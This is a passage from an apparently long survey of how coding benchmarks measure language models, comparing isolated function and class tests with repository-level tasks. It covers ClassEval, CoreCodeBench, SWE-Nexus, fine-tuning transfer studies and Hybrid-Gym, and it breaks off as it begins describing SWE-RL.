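| Error | Meaning | ClassEval (%) | Older real classes (%) | Newer real classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssertionError | The code ran but failed a check | 71.8 | 5.3 | 17.6 |
| AttributeError | The code asked an object for something it doesn't have | 2.1 | 49.4 | 45.7 |
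| TypeError | The code used the wrong kind of value | 2.3 | 22.1 | 23.8 |
| NameError | The code used a name that doesn't exist | 14.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Rahman and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in object-oriented programming, since the models often misjudged what an object contains. None of the errors were Python syntax errors.

Removing every docstring lowered the models' average scores by only 0.4 to 3.1 points, and 87% of the individual results didn't change. This is odd for a test of whether code matches its description. Perhaps the models could infer enough from the method names, or perhaps many tests depended on details missing from the docstrings.

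The researchers also tried adding two complete classes to the prompt, with skeletons similar to the target class's. On the newer classes, this raised scores by an average of 4.3 points when some docstrings were missing, 3.6 when all were missing and 1.6 when none were. The gains were statistically significant only when some docstrings were missing, and then for five of the seven models. The examples came from the older set of classes, not from the target's own project, so they could show a model how similar code usually looks but generally not what the target's project contained.

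### What the models could not see

For example, SubdomainMiddleware, one of the real classes, helps a website work out which subdomain a visitor has requested. According to its docstring, one method returns the domain to use for this. In the original code, the method's only line is `return get_domain()`, which calls a function outside the class. The skeleton doesn't mention `get_domain`, so even an excellent programmer would have to invent another way to find the domain. That solution might pass or fail, depending on how closely the tests followed the original code.

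Rahman and colleagues looked for signs that such dependencies explained the drop. They divided the classes into two groups by coupling, a measure of how many other classes a class uses, and found a similar gap in both. Adjusting for how much of the code the tests exercised also made little difference. They concluded that dependence on other code was not the main cause. But coupling is a rough measure and might miss a case like SubdomainMiddleware, which needs an outside function rather than another class. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis can't rule out missing context, because no class came with its project, and they write that missing context probably accounts for part of the gap.

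GPT-5's results also suggest that something other than skill was limiting the scores. Averaged class by class, its score was 61 points lower on the older real classes than on ClassEval, and 57 points lower on the newer ones. Qwen 2.5 Coder, a much smaller model released about a year earlier, fell by 50 and 44 points. The seven models' ClassEval scores were within about five points of one another, so GPT-5 apparently did no better than Qwen on real classes. A stronger model should have scored higher unless missing information or unfair tests were limiting both.

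RepoClassBench, a 2024 benchmark that gives models a description of each class and some project context, provides mixed evidence on whether a lack of context is the main obstacle. Its baseline scores for Python were 24% to 34%, almost the same as those Rahman and colleagues found on their own benchmark. They take this as a hint that context isn't the main obstacle, but caution that the two benchmarks use different tests. They also report that tools for exploring the project and revising the answer raised RepoClassBench scores by 40 to 54 points, which suggests that the right information can matter a great deal.

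Unlike critics of isolated tests, Rahman and colleagues want more of these tests, to find out whether an agent that fails on a whole project can write a correct class at all. Their own test can't show this yet, because it didn't let models look up `get_domain`, which an agent working in a project could do.

### Large drops without any project code

Scores can fall just as far between two tests that both use isolated functions. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ran six models on HumanEval and on BigCodeBench-Hard, a set of 148 difficult functions, many of which use outside libraries. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 162 of the 164 HumanEval problems (98.8%) but only 39 of the harder ones (26.4%). The lower score is about the same as GPT-4o's on RepoCod, although neither HumanEval nor BigCodeBench-Hard requires knowledge of a particular project. The models'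 ranking also changed, with Llama 3.3 70B last of the six on HumanEval and first on BigCodeBench-Hard, where it solved 47 problems.

Some failures were genuine mistakes, such as flawed algorithms and overlooked special cases. Others came from vague instructions combined with tests that accepted only one interpretation. One task was to write a program that goes through every address in a network range. Claude failed because it skipped two addresses that networks conventionally reserve for other purposes, while Llama followed the instruction literally and passed.

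Class-level tasks can also be made harder without adding a surrounding project. *ClassEval-Pro* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks made by merging classes from recent GitHub projects, using only files that needed nothing beyond Python's standard library. The classes average 113 lines, compared with 46 in ClassEval. The best of five models, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a pass@1 of 45.6%. The researchers attributed 56% of the 500 failures they examined to faulty logic and 38% to dependency errors, and identified coordination between methods as the main difficulty. When models wrote each method without seeing the others, one score fell to 1.3%.

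Stricter testing also lowers scores. A solution must pass every test for its problem, and HumanEval has about eight tests per problem while RepoCod has about 314. If each test independently had a 1% chance of exposing a subtle fault, eight tests would catch it 8% of the time and 314 would catch it 96% of the time. Real tests overlap, so the difference would be smaller in practice. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment, EvalPlus, in which adding tests to HumanEval without changing the problems reduced scores by 19% to 29%.

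The same percentage can mean different things depending on how the tests are scored. In *PolyCodeEval*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to write 2,324 functions from 58 real projects in five programming languages. The functions that built passed an average of 91.0% of their tests, but only 48.8% of all the functions both built and passed every test. RepoCod reports the stricter kind of score and *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* the more forgiving kind, so their similar results of about 27% and 25% to 34% don't show that real functions and real classes are equally hard.

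### Changing only the surrounding code

To measure the effect of missing context, researchers would need to test the same model on one set of functions from real projects, with the same descriptions, tests and scoring each time. The model would write each function in a single answer, once with relevant project code and once without. A third run with unrelated code of the same length would help, because irrelevant files can lower scores, as they seemed to in CodeFuse-CR-Bench. Letting the model search the project and test its work would need to be a separate comparison, so that the benefit of having information isn't confused with the benefit of taking more steps.

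RepoCod's runs with and without project code come close to this design, and GPT-4o scored about 16 points higher with the code. PolyCodeEval offers a similar comparison for newer models. In the runs without context, the model received the function's signature and a description. In the others, a method called RepoCoder searched the project for related code, had the model draft the function, and used the draft to search again. The model then wrote a second version, but it couldn't run any code.

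| Language | GPT-5.4 without retrieved code (%) | GPT-5.4 with RepoCoder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 42.5 | 42.1 |
| Java | 33.3 | 65.4 |
| Go | 46.6 | 72.2 |
| C++ | 52.4 | 78.5 |
| JavaScript | 55.0 | 77.3 |
| All | 48.8 | 71.7 |

Providing project code raised GPT-5.4's overall score by 23 points, Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 18 and DeepSeek-V4 Pro's by 15. Missing context is therefore a substantial cause of low scores on real code, but not the only one, since GPT-5.4 still failed 28% of the functions with that code. Scores also depend on how a method selects and uses the code. With AlignCoder, a more recent retrieval method, GPT-5.4 scored only 50.3%.

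In Python, the language of the other benchmarks in this section, GPT-5.4 gained nothing from RepoCoder, while the other two models gained 4 and 10 points. GPT-4o benefited much more from context in RepoCod. The benchmarks' descriptions might explain part of this difference. RepoCod uses the developers' docstrings, whereas a language model wrote PolyCodeEval's descriptions after reading the original code, so they may already contain details that a model would otherwise have to find in the project.

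In a second PolyCodeEval comparison, Yang and colleagues had models write a whole file, then took out individual functions and tested them separately. Across 1,891 functions, GPT-5.4 scored 55.0% this way, compared with 50.1% when it wrote each function alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 40.2% to 51.6%. The researchers attribute the gains to the related code in the file. However, the models also received descriptions of the file's other functions and had to write those functions too, so the gains don't measure the effect of context alone.

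Running models as agents had mixed results. When GPT-5.4 wrote each of 150 whole files in a single answer, 55.3% passed every test, compared with 76.7% when it worked as an agent in Codex. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 57.3% to 56.7% when it worked in Claude Code, where 20 of the 150 runs crashed, timed out or otherwise produced nothing testable.

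## Splitting repository tasks into parts and joining them again

Models usually score lower on bigger coding tasks, but this doesn't show that they are bad at connecting the parts, because more steps also mean more chances to fail. Testing whether connecting the parts causes extra failures requires knowing what score to expect on the whole task if it didn't, and the scores on the parts narrow that down less than one might expect.

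### Three scores and one outcome

Suppose an agent works through 100 bug reports. It finds the right code in 80, makes the right edit in 70 and tests its work properly in 90. If success at one step has nothing to do with success at the others, all three steps succeed in about half of the reports:

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504

Without that assumption, the three scores allow a wide range. The agent fails 20 times at finding, 30 times at editing and 10 times at testing. If no two failures fall on the same report, 60 reports go wrong and 40 succeed. If the failures pile up on the same 30 reports, the other 70 succeed. For k steps with success rates p₁ to pₖ, the limits are

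max(0, p₁ + … + pₖ − (k − 1)) ≤ success on the whole ≤ min(p₁, …, pₖ)

The range widens quickly as steps are added. Five steps at 90% each could give anything from 50% to 90%, and ten such steps anything from 0% to 90%.

Real failures probably do overlap. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, examined 45,769 tasks that Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted in OpenHands, a widely used harness. They trained a program to predict whether the agent would ever solve a task, and measured how often the program rated a solved task above an unsolved one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The program scored 0.846 using features of the human fix, such as how many separate places it changes, and 0.839 using features of the project, such as its size and number of folders. Using both sets raised the score to only 0.861.

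If large projects make code hard to find and scattered changes make it hard to edit, the small gain suggests that the two difficulties tend to occur in the same tasks. The actual success rate would then be higher than the product of the separate rates for finding and editing. But this evidence is indirect, because the data don't record which step failed, and both sets of features may partly reflect which project a task comes from.

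### When the test supplies the location

An isolated editing test gives the model the correct location every time, including in the 20 reports where it would not have found the code itself. Success on the whole job depends on a different number, the share of correct edits among the reports where the model's own search succeeded:

whole = P(find) × P(edit | found) × P(test | found and edited)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the model edits 70 of the 100 reports correctly when the test supplies the location, for an isolated score of 70%. Its success rate on the 80 reports where its own search succeeds still depends on which 20 the search misses. If it would have edited all 20 wrongly even with the location, it edits 70 of the 80 correctly, or 87.5%. If it would have edited all 20 correctly, it edits only 50 of the 80 correctly, or 62.5%.

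Telling the model where to edit may also change how well it edits. The exact lines can help it infer the kind of repair needed, but it may miss useful code that it would have read while searching.

In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much such help improves agents' results on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and two harder collections. They ran GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the SWE-agent harness and added one piece of correct information to the prompt at a time. The agents could still explore the project and run code.

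| Information supplied | Bug fixes solved (%) | New features solved (%) | Refactorings solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 13.3 | 28.4 |
| Existing tests that must still pass | 29.2 | 15.6 | 29.9 |
| Lines to change | 37.1 | 21.6 | 39.0 |
| Functions that the new code should call | 37.7 | 21.2 | 50.0 |
| Chain of calls around the lines to change | 39.8 | 22.6 | 40.9 |
| New tests that the change must pass | 67.3 | 59.5 | 70.4 |

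Telling the agents which lines to change raised their success on bug fixes by 13.9 points, but they still failed 63% of these tasks. Finding the right location is therefore only part of the problem, as it was for Claude 2 on SWE-bench. Giving the agents the new tests helped far more, largely because bug reports are often vague and the tests specify exactly what the project required. When Li and colleagues replaced the test code with a written summary of the requirements, the benefit shrank by only 4%. This suggests that understanding the request is a large part of the work, and splitting tasks into finding, editing and testing leaves it out.

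The gains are also not additive. Adding all five to the starting score for bug fixes would give 118%. When Li and colleagues supplied all the information at once, the agents solved at least 97% of tasks in each combination of model and benchmark they tried. The pieces of information overlap, but they also make each other more useful, since a failing test helps an agent more when it knows which lines to change. The agents were given the same tests used to grade them, so 97% is not a realistic target.

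### How closely search tracks success

*FAILFORGE* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026) measured localization precision in complete runs on SWE-bench Verified, meaning the share of the source files edited by the agent that the human fix also changed. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model running in OpenHands, had a precision of 0.46 on the tasks it solved and 0.38 on those it didn't. The gap should have been much wider if finding the right file largely decided the outcome.

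This is partly because the measure is loose. An agent that edits the right file and one unnecessary file gets 0.5 and may still pass every test, while one that edits only the right file but makes a bad edit gets 1 and fails. A correct repair can also be in a different file from the human repair.

In one experiment, a sub-task score even fell while end-to-end success rose. Lv and colleagues trained a model on successful runs by a stronger one, and its success rate rose from 54.0% to 59.6%, but its localization precision fell to 0.44 on solved tasks and 0.33 on unsolved ones. The model also checked the problem before editing in 94.0% of runs, up from 76.2%, and its median number of edits fell from 16.5 to 10.7. A developer who tracked only localization precision would have thought the training had made the agent worse. The researchers' full method later raised success to 66.2% and precision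 to 0.52 on solved tasks and 0.45 on unsolved ones, so the two measures are related, but only loosely.

### What retries can add

The calculations so far give the agent one chance at each step. With three independent tries at an edit that succeeds 70% of the time, and a reliable check that recognizes a correct result, the agent succeeds in

1 − (1 − 0.7)³ = 0.973

or 97.3% of cases. Three tries at every step, each with a reliable check, would raise the three-step job from 50.4% to 96.4%:

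0.992 × 0.973 × 0.999 = 0.964

This is well above the 70% limit for single tries. An agent that finishes 40% of its jobs and one that finishes 96% could therefore have the same scores on the three parts.

In practice, repeated tries are far from independent. A 70% average could mean that a model always solves 70 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 30, so retrying doesn't help. Similarly, Al-Haque and Johnson found that the agent solved 49.8% of tasks in every run, 32.5% in none, and 17.7% in only some. If every task had matched the agent's average success rate of 59.3%, five runs would all have succeeded on about 7% of tasks and all failed on about 1%. The number of runs per task varied, and tasks with few runs are more likely to show uniform results, but this can't explain such a large difference.

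Qwen3.5-4B shows the same pattern. Lv and colleagues report that it solved 54.0% of SWE-bench Verified in one attempt, 68.8% within three and 72.0% within five. If each attempt had an independent 54% chance of success, it would have solved 90.3% within three and 97.9% within five. The hidden tests decided when to stop, so a faulty check doesn't explain the shortfall. The researchers also gave a much larger model, Kimi K2.6, five more attempts at 832 training tasks it had already failed five times, and it solved 119. With a short hint based on its failed attempts and the human fix, it solved 352. Many of the failures evidently happened because the model lacked something that more attempts alone didn't provide.

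In real work, an agent also has no hidden tests it can use to decide when to stop. When Li and colleagues asked agents to write a test that reproduced the reported problem, only 20.5% of the tests fully reproduced it. Another 55.5% missed some cases, and in the remaining 24% the agent failed to reproduce the problem or couldn't work out how to run the project. An incomplete test still catches some mistakes, but it can also lead an agent to treat a half-finished repair as done.

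### CoreCodeBench

Scores on different parts are easier to compare when the parts come from the same code. *CoreCodeBench* (Fu, Guan and colleagues, 2025) has about 1,500 tasks built from 12 Python projects. A program ran each project's tests and recorded which functions called which. A language model then picked out the central lines of a function, and the program kept them as a possible task only if the project's tests could detect their removal.

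The researchers made three kinds of task from such functions. In a development task, the model writes the missing lines from a description. In a bug-fixing task, those lines are replaced with faulty code written by another language model, and the tested model repairs it. In a test-driven task, the model gets the tests instead of a description. All three are isolated sub-tasks because, although the prompt includes project code, it shows where to work, and the model answers once without running anything.

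Fu and colleagues argue that benchmarks with a single kind of task hide differences between models, and their results give this some support. OpenAI's o1-mini and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-max averaged almost the same pass@1 across the three kinds of task (44.8% and 44.6%), but Qwen2.5-max scored 11 points higher on development and o1-mini scored 7 points higher on test-driven tasks. Qwen2.5-max and ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-pro both scored about 58% on development, but Qwen2.5-max fixed only 28% of the bugs while Doubao fixed 41%, a difference that a developer could act on.

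The 16 models still rank similarly overall on the three kinds of task. The rank correlation is 0.86 between development and test-driven tasks, 0.80 between development and bug fixing, and 0.75 between bug fixing and test-driven tasks. Most of the differences between the models appear to be common to all three. The models generally scored lowest on bug fixing, but its solutions average 38 lines, compared with 17 for development and 14 for test-driven tasks, so length may explain some of the difference.

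Scores fell sharply when a task covered several functions that call one another. The model had to write them all in one response, without running them. Development tasks of this kind averaged 3.85 functions, and test-driven ones averaged 4.07. The "expected" columns below show the single-function score raised to the power of that average, which is roughly the score if each function succeeded or failed independently.

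| Model | Development, one function (%) | Several (%) | Expected (%) | Test-driven, one function (%) | Several (%) | Expected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.6 | 13.9 | 17.5 | 61.4 | 17.1 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.9 | 3.8 | 15.8 | 61.0 | 8.1 | 13.3 |
| o4-mini | 59.3 | 6.6 | 13.4 | 70.2 | 20.2 | 23.7 |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 57.7 | 0.0 | 12.0 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| Grok-3 | 56.2 | 14.5 | 10.8 | 53.7 | 7.4 | 7.9 |

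Fu and colleagues conclude that writing several related functions takes additional abilities, such as planning the order of the work. But for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3, simple multiplication predicts most of the drop. GPT-4.1 fell well below its expected scores, so some models may have had real trouble with the longer tasks. Doubao-1.5-pro's zeros look more like a technical problem. It passed 84% of the tests on single-function development tasks but only 3% on tasks with several functions, which could happen if its long answers were cut off or were in a form the program couldn't use.

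The expected scores are rough because some of the added functions are small helpers that may be easier than the average task, and because a joined task can inherit flaws from any of its parts. Experienced engineers checked a sample of the development tasks and found 78.55% acceptable. If flaws were independent, a task made by joining four development tasks would have only a 38% chance of being free of them.

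The evidence about planning is also thin. Fu and colleagues note that nearly all the models wrote the functions in the order the prompt listed them, but that order is weak evidence of how a model worked out its answer. The one exception, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, solved none of the development tasks that had several functions.

Model rankings on single-function tasks were similar to those on larger test-driven tasks, with a rank correlation of 0.83, but less similar to those on larger development tasks, at 0.49. Many scores in the second comparison are so low that a few tasks could change a model's rank. Only ten bug-fixing tasks involved several functions, and 15 of the 16 models solved none of them.

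### SWE-Nexus

The models in CoreCodeBench couldn't test their work, so the benchmark can't show what happens when an agent notices a mistake and goes back to it. In *SWE-Nexus*, Yu, Miao and colleagues (2026) joined tasks for agents that can test their work. To make each small task, they ran one test file from a project, recorded which functions it used, and replaced the contents of those functions with placeholders. They kept the task if every test passed on the original code and at least one failed after the removal.

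To make a larger task, their program combined the removals made for several test files, counting shared functions once, and then checked that each file still had at least one failing test. The agent receives a written description of the missing behavior and the damaged project, but not the selected test files. The 600 tasks cover six programming languages; 116 use one test file and 484 combine two to nine. The agent solves a task only if all the hidden tests pass.

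One of the joined tasks comes from cloud-init, a tool that sets up new cloud servers. The agent had to restore code that reads and writes two kinds of network settings. Qwen3.5-Plus, working in Claude Code, wrote the missing functions, which passed its first checks. It then ran a wider set of the project's tests, got 14 failures and 12 errors, and traced them to another missing function in a different file. After it fixed this, all seven hidden tests passed. Multiplying single-try scores would have counted the overlooked function as a final failure.

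Yu and colleagues report results at three difficulty levels. The solved rates and partial scores below are for single attempts in Claude Code. The partial score gives credit for each passing test, weighted by how much of the removed code the test covers.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test files, median | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Removed functions, median | 11 | 30 | 119 |
| Lines changed to restore the code, median | 109.5 | 418 | 1,555 |
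| Solved, average of 12 models (%) | 55.2 | 20.4 | 7.4 |
| Partial score, average of 12 models (%) | 69.3 | 50.0 | 28.1 |
| Solved by Claude Opus 4.8 (%) | 80.4 | 32.9 | 17.3 |

The same 12 models attempted the tasks at all three levels, with the same harness and the same limits of 200 turns and 6,600 seconds per attempt, so a change of model or harness can't explain the drop from Easy to Hard. Keeping the harness fixed matters because Claude Opus 4.8 solved 37.8% of all the tasks in Claude Code, but only 29.7% in OpenCode and 26.5% in Cline.

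The levels also differ in how much code the agent must restore, not only in the number of joined parts. Yu and colleagues rate each task by its number of test files and by the number of lines to restore, then assign it the higher of the two levels, so a task with a single test file can be Hard. The median Hard task has four times as many test files as the median Easy one but 14 times as many lines to restore, and the agent gets no extra time. In 229 of the 484 joined tasks, the parts fall into separate groups that share none of the removed functions, so those tasks may require little coordination between groups.

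Multiplying success rates again gives roughly the observed result. If an agent solves 55.2% of tasks with two test files, and pairs of files succeed or fail independently, it should solve 30.5% of tasks with four files and 9.3% of those with eight. The actual averages were 20.4% and 7.4%. The parts of Hard tasks are also larger, which should lower the scores further, so these averages are not evidence of a special weakness in joining parts. A direct test would be to run the same agent on each part alone and then on the joined task.

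All-or-nothing scoring also makes the drop look steeper, as it does in benchmarks that grade whole projects. In a task from FlowFuse, a JavaScript project, Qwen3.5-Plus passed 128 of 141 hidden tests and got a partial score of 91.6%, but the task counted as unsolved. The agent had little reason to keep working, because all 351 visible tests it ran had passed.

More attempts helped only slightly here as well. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 17.3% of Hard tasks with one attempt and 22.9% with four. If every attempt had an independent 17.3% chance of success on every task, four attempts would have solved 53%.

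Results on Easy tasks predicted the models' ranking on Hard tasks well, but were a poor guide to how many Hard tasks each model would solve. The rank correlation between the two levels was 0.89 across the 12 models. The clearest exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ranked sixth on Easy tasks and tenth on Hard ones. The ranking also depended on the scoring method. Over all 600 tasks in Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 37.8% and GPT-5.5 solved 33.7%, but GPT-5.5 had the higher partial score, 59.7% to 51.3%.

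## Whether training gains on one kind of task carry over to another

The models that did best on SWE-Nexus's easy tasks mostly did best on its hard ones too. But a ranking can't show whether training a model on small tasks makes it better at large ones, or whether training it to fix reported issues also helps it write better functions. Researchers who have tested such transfer directly report quite different results.

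### Seven issue-fixing models on other Django tasks

Shibaev and colleagues, most of them at the programming-tools company JetBrains, think researchers infer too much about general coding ability from a few benchmark scores. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues, 2026), they tested whether training for SWE-bench makes a model better at repository work in general. If it does, the model should also do better on other tasks in Django, the most common project in SWE-bench Verified, with 46% of its tasks.

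The three isolated sub-tasks are built from 359 methods in Django 4.0.4, half of which have four lines or fewer. For generation, the model gets a method's opening line, a docstring and the rest of the file, and writes the body. For completion, it gets the file up to about halfway through the method, without the added docstring, and writes the remaining lines. For repair, it gets a file with one broken method and the error output from Django's tests, and must find and rewrite the method. The model answers once and can't run anything. The study also includes 341 self-contained puzzles from LiveCodeBench as a more distant comparison.

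The evaluation covered seven public models that their developers had fine-tuned (trained further from an existing model) to fix issues as agents. The table shows each model's gain or loss, in percentage points, relative to the model it started from.

| Fine-tuned model | SWE-bench Verified | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands LM 32B | +30.2 | +2.5 | −11.4 | −33.4 | −2.3 |
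| Skywork-SWE | +31.0 | +4.7 | −2.5 | −5.6 | −0.9 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | +33.2 | +2.5 | −5.0 | −7.2 | −2.9 |
| R2EGym-32B-Agent | +27.4 | +3.3 | −2.0 | −6.7 | +1.5 |
| R2EGym-7B-Agent | +17.2 | +2.0 | −9.8 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | +13.4 | −47.1 | −48.8 | −16.2 | −8.5 |
| DeepSWE-Preview | +19.2 | +0.3 | +0.8 | +4.5 | −0.9 |

SWE-agent-LM-32B gained the most on SWE-bench Verified, going from 7.0% to 40.2%. On the Django tasks, it wrote 239 of the 359 methods correctly, up from 230 for its starting model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. But it completed fewer methods than the starting model (198, down from 216), repaired fewer (144, down from 170), and solved fewer LiveCodeBench puzzles (86, down from 96). The drop in repair is the most surprising, since repair is the closest of these tasks to the issue fixing that SWE-bench Verified tests.

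In the 28 comparisons outside SWE-bench, 18 scores fell and 10 rose. Six of the ten rises were in generation, where only SWE-agent-LM-7B got worse. Six of the seven models got worse at completion, and six got worse at repair. The rises in generation are small, and Shibaev and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences because each model made one attempt per method and four of the seven started from the same model.

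### Format failures and the missing harness

The largest drops occurred because SWE-agent-LM-7B often wrapped its code in the kind of tags an agent would use, and the scoring program couldn't read the result. Across the three Django tasks, formatting or parsing errors made up 47.2% of the cases where a fine-tuned model failed and its starting model had succeeded. The rest were real mistakes, such as code that ran but failed a test.

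Shibaev and colleagues report that the two models that sometimes ignored the instructions were SWE-agent-LM-7B and OpenHands LM 32B. Without them, 11 scores fell and 9 rose, and the average over the three Django tasks dropped only from about 53% to 51%. The study is therefore weak evidence that training for SWE-bench damages other skills, but better evidence that large gains can fail to carry over to other tasks, because these five models had gained 17 to 33 points on SWE-bench Verified. However, those SWE-bench scores come from the developers' own reports, not from runs under common conditions.

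The main tests also ran the models without the harness they had been trained in. In one additional experiment, the researchers ran the generation task in the SWE-agent harness, where the models had to open the file themselves and finish within ten steps.

| Model | Generation, single answer (%) | Generation, ten steps in SWE-agent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9 | 0.0 |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9 | 24.5 |
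| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1 | 8.6 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6 | 39.6 |

Training on issue fixing raised the larger model's score on a different task, writing methods, by 31 points when it worked in the harness. Before that training, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could write most of the methods when it only had to answer, but almost none when it had to operate the tools. Trouble with the tools probably also explains part of its 7.0% score on SWE-bench Verified, so a model could improve a lot on that benchmark without becoming much better at programming. With 75 steps, the trained model, SWE-agent-LM-32B, reached 63.5% on writing methods, about what either 32B model scored without the harness. The researchers didn't test the starting model with 75 steps, so it is unknown how much of the 31-point gap would remain if both models had that many.

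### Training on one Django task at a time

Shibaev and colleagues also fine-tuned two models separately for each Django task, using 3,180 other methods from the project. They kept classes related by inheritance together in either the training or the test set, so that a model couldn't learn answers from inherited code.

| Model and training task | Generation | Completion | Repair | LiveCodeBench |
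|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, generation | **+7.0** | −5.6 | −4.5 | −5.3 |
| 32B, completion | +2.0 | **+14.5** | −22.8 | −2.9 |
| 32B, repair | +5.0 | −3.4 | **+8.9** | −2.6 |
| 7B, generation | **+5.3** | −0.8 | −2.0 | +1.2 |
| 7B, completion | −33.2 | **+13.1** | −16.4 | −0.3 |
| 7B, repair | +2.8 | +0.3 | **+23.1** | −0.3 |

Every model improved on the task it had practiced (in bold). Of the 18 scores on other tasks, 13 fell and 5 rose. Training on completion lowered the other scores most, perhaps because the answer to a completion task is only the second half of a method, while generation and repair both require a whole one. The researchers attribute the smaller model's very low scores to this kind of overfitting to a format.

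Training on repair did help with generation at both model sizes. It raised the 32B model's generation score by 5.0 points, compared with 7.0 from training on generation itself. Some one-way transfer would make sense, since repair requires finding the broken method as well as writing a correct one, while generation requires only the writing. But these are only two results, both from a single training recipe that the researchers deliberately left untuned.

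In this experiment, training on one isolated sub-task did little to improve performance on others. These six models were not run on SWE-bench Verified, so the experiment doesn't show whether such training would help with an end-to-end task.

### Hybrid-Gym

Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HYBRID-GYM*, tested that question and got large gains. They began by sorting the steps of successful agents by purpose. On SWE-bench, 49% of the steps went to exploring the project, 28% to checking the solution and 13% to writing it. Exploring and editing don't require a project to run, so the researchers designed practice tasks that skip the laborious work of installing one:

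- In function localization, the agent gets a short description of a function without its name, finds it among an average of 2,925 in the project, and writes its docstring.
- In issue localization, it finds the code behind a reported issue and leaves a comment there with a plan for the fix.
- In dependency search, it finds everything that a given function directly calls and marks each definition with a comment.
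- In function generation, it rewrites a function whose body the researchers have removed.

Only function generation involves writing working code. Three stronger models, Qwen3-235B and two versions of Claude Sonnet, carried out the tasks in the OpenHands harness. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder on 4,470 successful trajectories (records of an agent's steps) from 762 projects.

They tested the result on three end-to-end benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified; SWT-Bench Verified, where the agent writes tests that reproduce an issue; and Commit-0 Lite, where it fills in the missing code of whole libraries. For comparison, they included three sets of issue-fixing trajectories and a mixed set from *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig, 2025).

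| Training data for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | SWE-bench Verified (%) | SWT-Bench Verified (%) | Commit-0 Lite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 | 9.01 | 8.34 |
| SWE-Gym (issue fixing) | 20.6 | 2.77 | 9.58 |
| R2E-Gym (issue fixing) | 34.4 | 4.39 | 11.56 |
| SWE-smith (issue fixing) | 40.2 | 10.62 | 12.38 |
| SWE-Playground (mixed) | 31.2 | 16.17 | 13.95 |
| Hybrid-Gym (four sub-tasks) | 32.4 | 16.86 | 13.45 |
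| Hybrid-Gym and SWE-Playground | 33.6 | 21.02 | 15.52 |

Hybrid-Gym includes none of the three tasks, but training on it raised their scores by 25.4, 7.9 and 5.1 points, matching the mixed set, which does include them. Shibaev and colleagues also tested the models in the R2E-Gym and SWE-smith rows, under the names R2EGym-32B-Agent and SWE-agent-LM-32B. Here both models gained on Commit-0, but the R2E-Gym model lost half its score on SWT-Bench. Training can thus fail to carry over between two end-to-end tasks, even in the same harness and on the same kind of project.

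Training on isolated sub-tasks is still not the best way to get a high SWE-bench score. *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (2026) reports that training on newer issue-fixing data alone brought the same 32B model to 55.7% on SWE-bench Verified.

### Which practice tasks failed

Xie and colleagues set four rules for a practice task. The first three concern what the agent learns, and the researchers paired each with a task that breaks it. The fourth is that a task should take few resources to set up, so that large datasets are practical to build.

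| Rule | Task that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The output has the same form as in the target tasks, an edit to the project's files | Function localization where the agent puts its plan in a message and edits nothing |
| The agent has to explore a project | LiveCodeBench puzzles placed in a dummy project |
| The agent has to make real decisions | Renaming a function without updating the code that uses it |

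None of the three transferred well to a set of 50 easier SWE-bench tasks. Performance collapsed when the researchers removed the file edits from the localization trajectories, even though the agent still searched for the function and planned the fix. The LiveCodeBench result is relevant to the criticism of isolated tests because its puzzles resemble HumanEval's. Training on them in the same harness with the same tools helped less than training on writing docstrings for functions in real projects.

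The trajectories came from stronger models, so Qwen2.5-Coder may have learned how to behave as an agent more than how to program. Before training, the 32B model repeated the same action three times in a row in 29% of its SWE-bench runs, compared with 2% afterward. The choice of teacher also mattered. OpenAI's o3-mini often wrote its reasoning in one turn and called a tool in the next, and a model trained on its trajectories stopped calling tools. The trajectories became useful after the researchers merged each pair of turns.

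Tool use can't be the whole explanation, because the agents that practiced on puzzles used the tools too. But those agents never practiced searching a large project. After training on Hybrid-Gym, the 32B model edited the right file in 75% of its attempts, up from 46%. A smaller experiment also suggests that practice at searching helps. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 12.8% on SWE-bench Verified after training on 500 function-localization trajectories, compared with 10.6% after training on SWE-Gym's 491 issue-fixing trajectories. However, the SWE-Gym data came from older teacher models, so this doesn't prove that localization is the better training task.

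Knowledge of particular projects seems to have mattered little. Training models to locate functions in the 12 SWE-bench projects worked no better than training them on other projects, and 500 trajectories from 500 projects worked better than 500 from seven. This may partly explain why models trained for SWE-bench had no special advantage on Django.

### SWE-RL

An earlier experiment found transfer from repository changes to single functions. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained Llama 3.3 70B on issues and the patches that had resolved them. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to a problem and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Each answer got the reward

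R = −1 if the format is wrong, and otherwise the similarity of the model's patch to the human one, from 0 to 1

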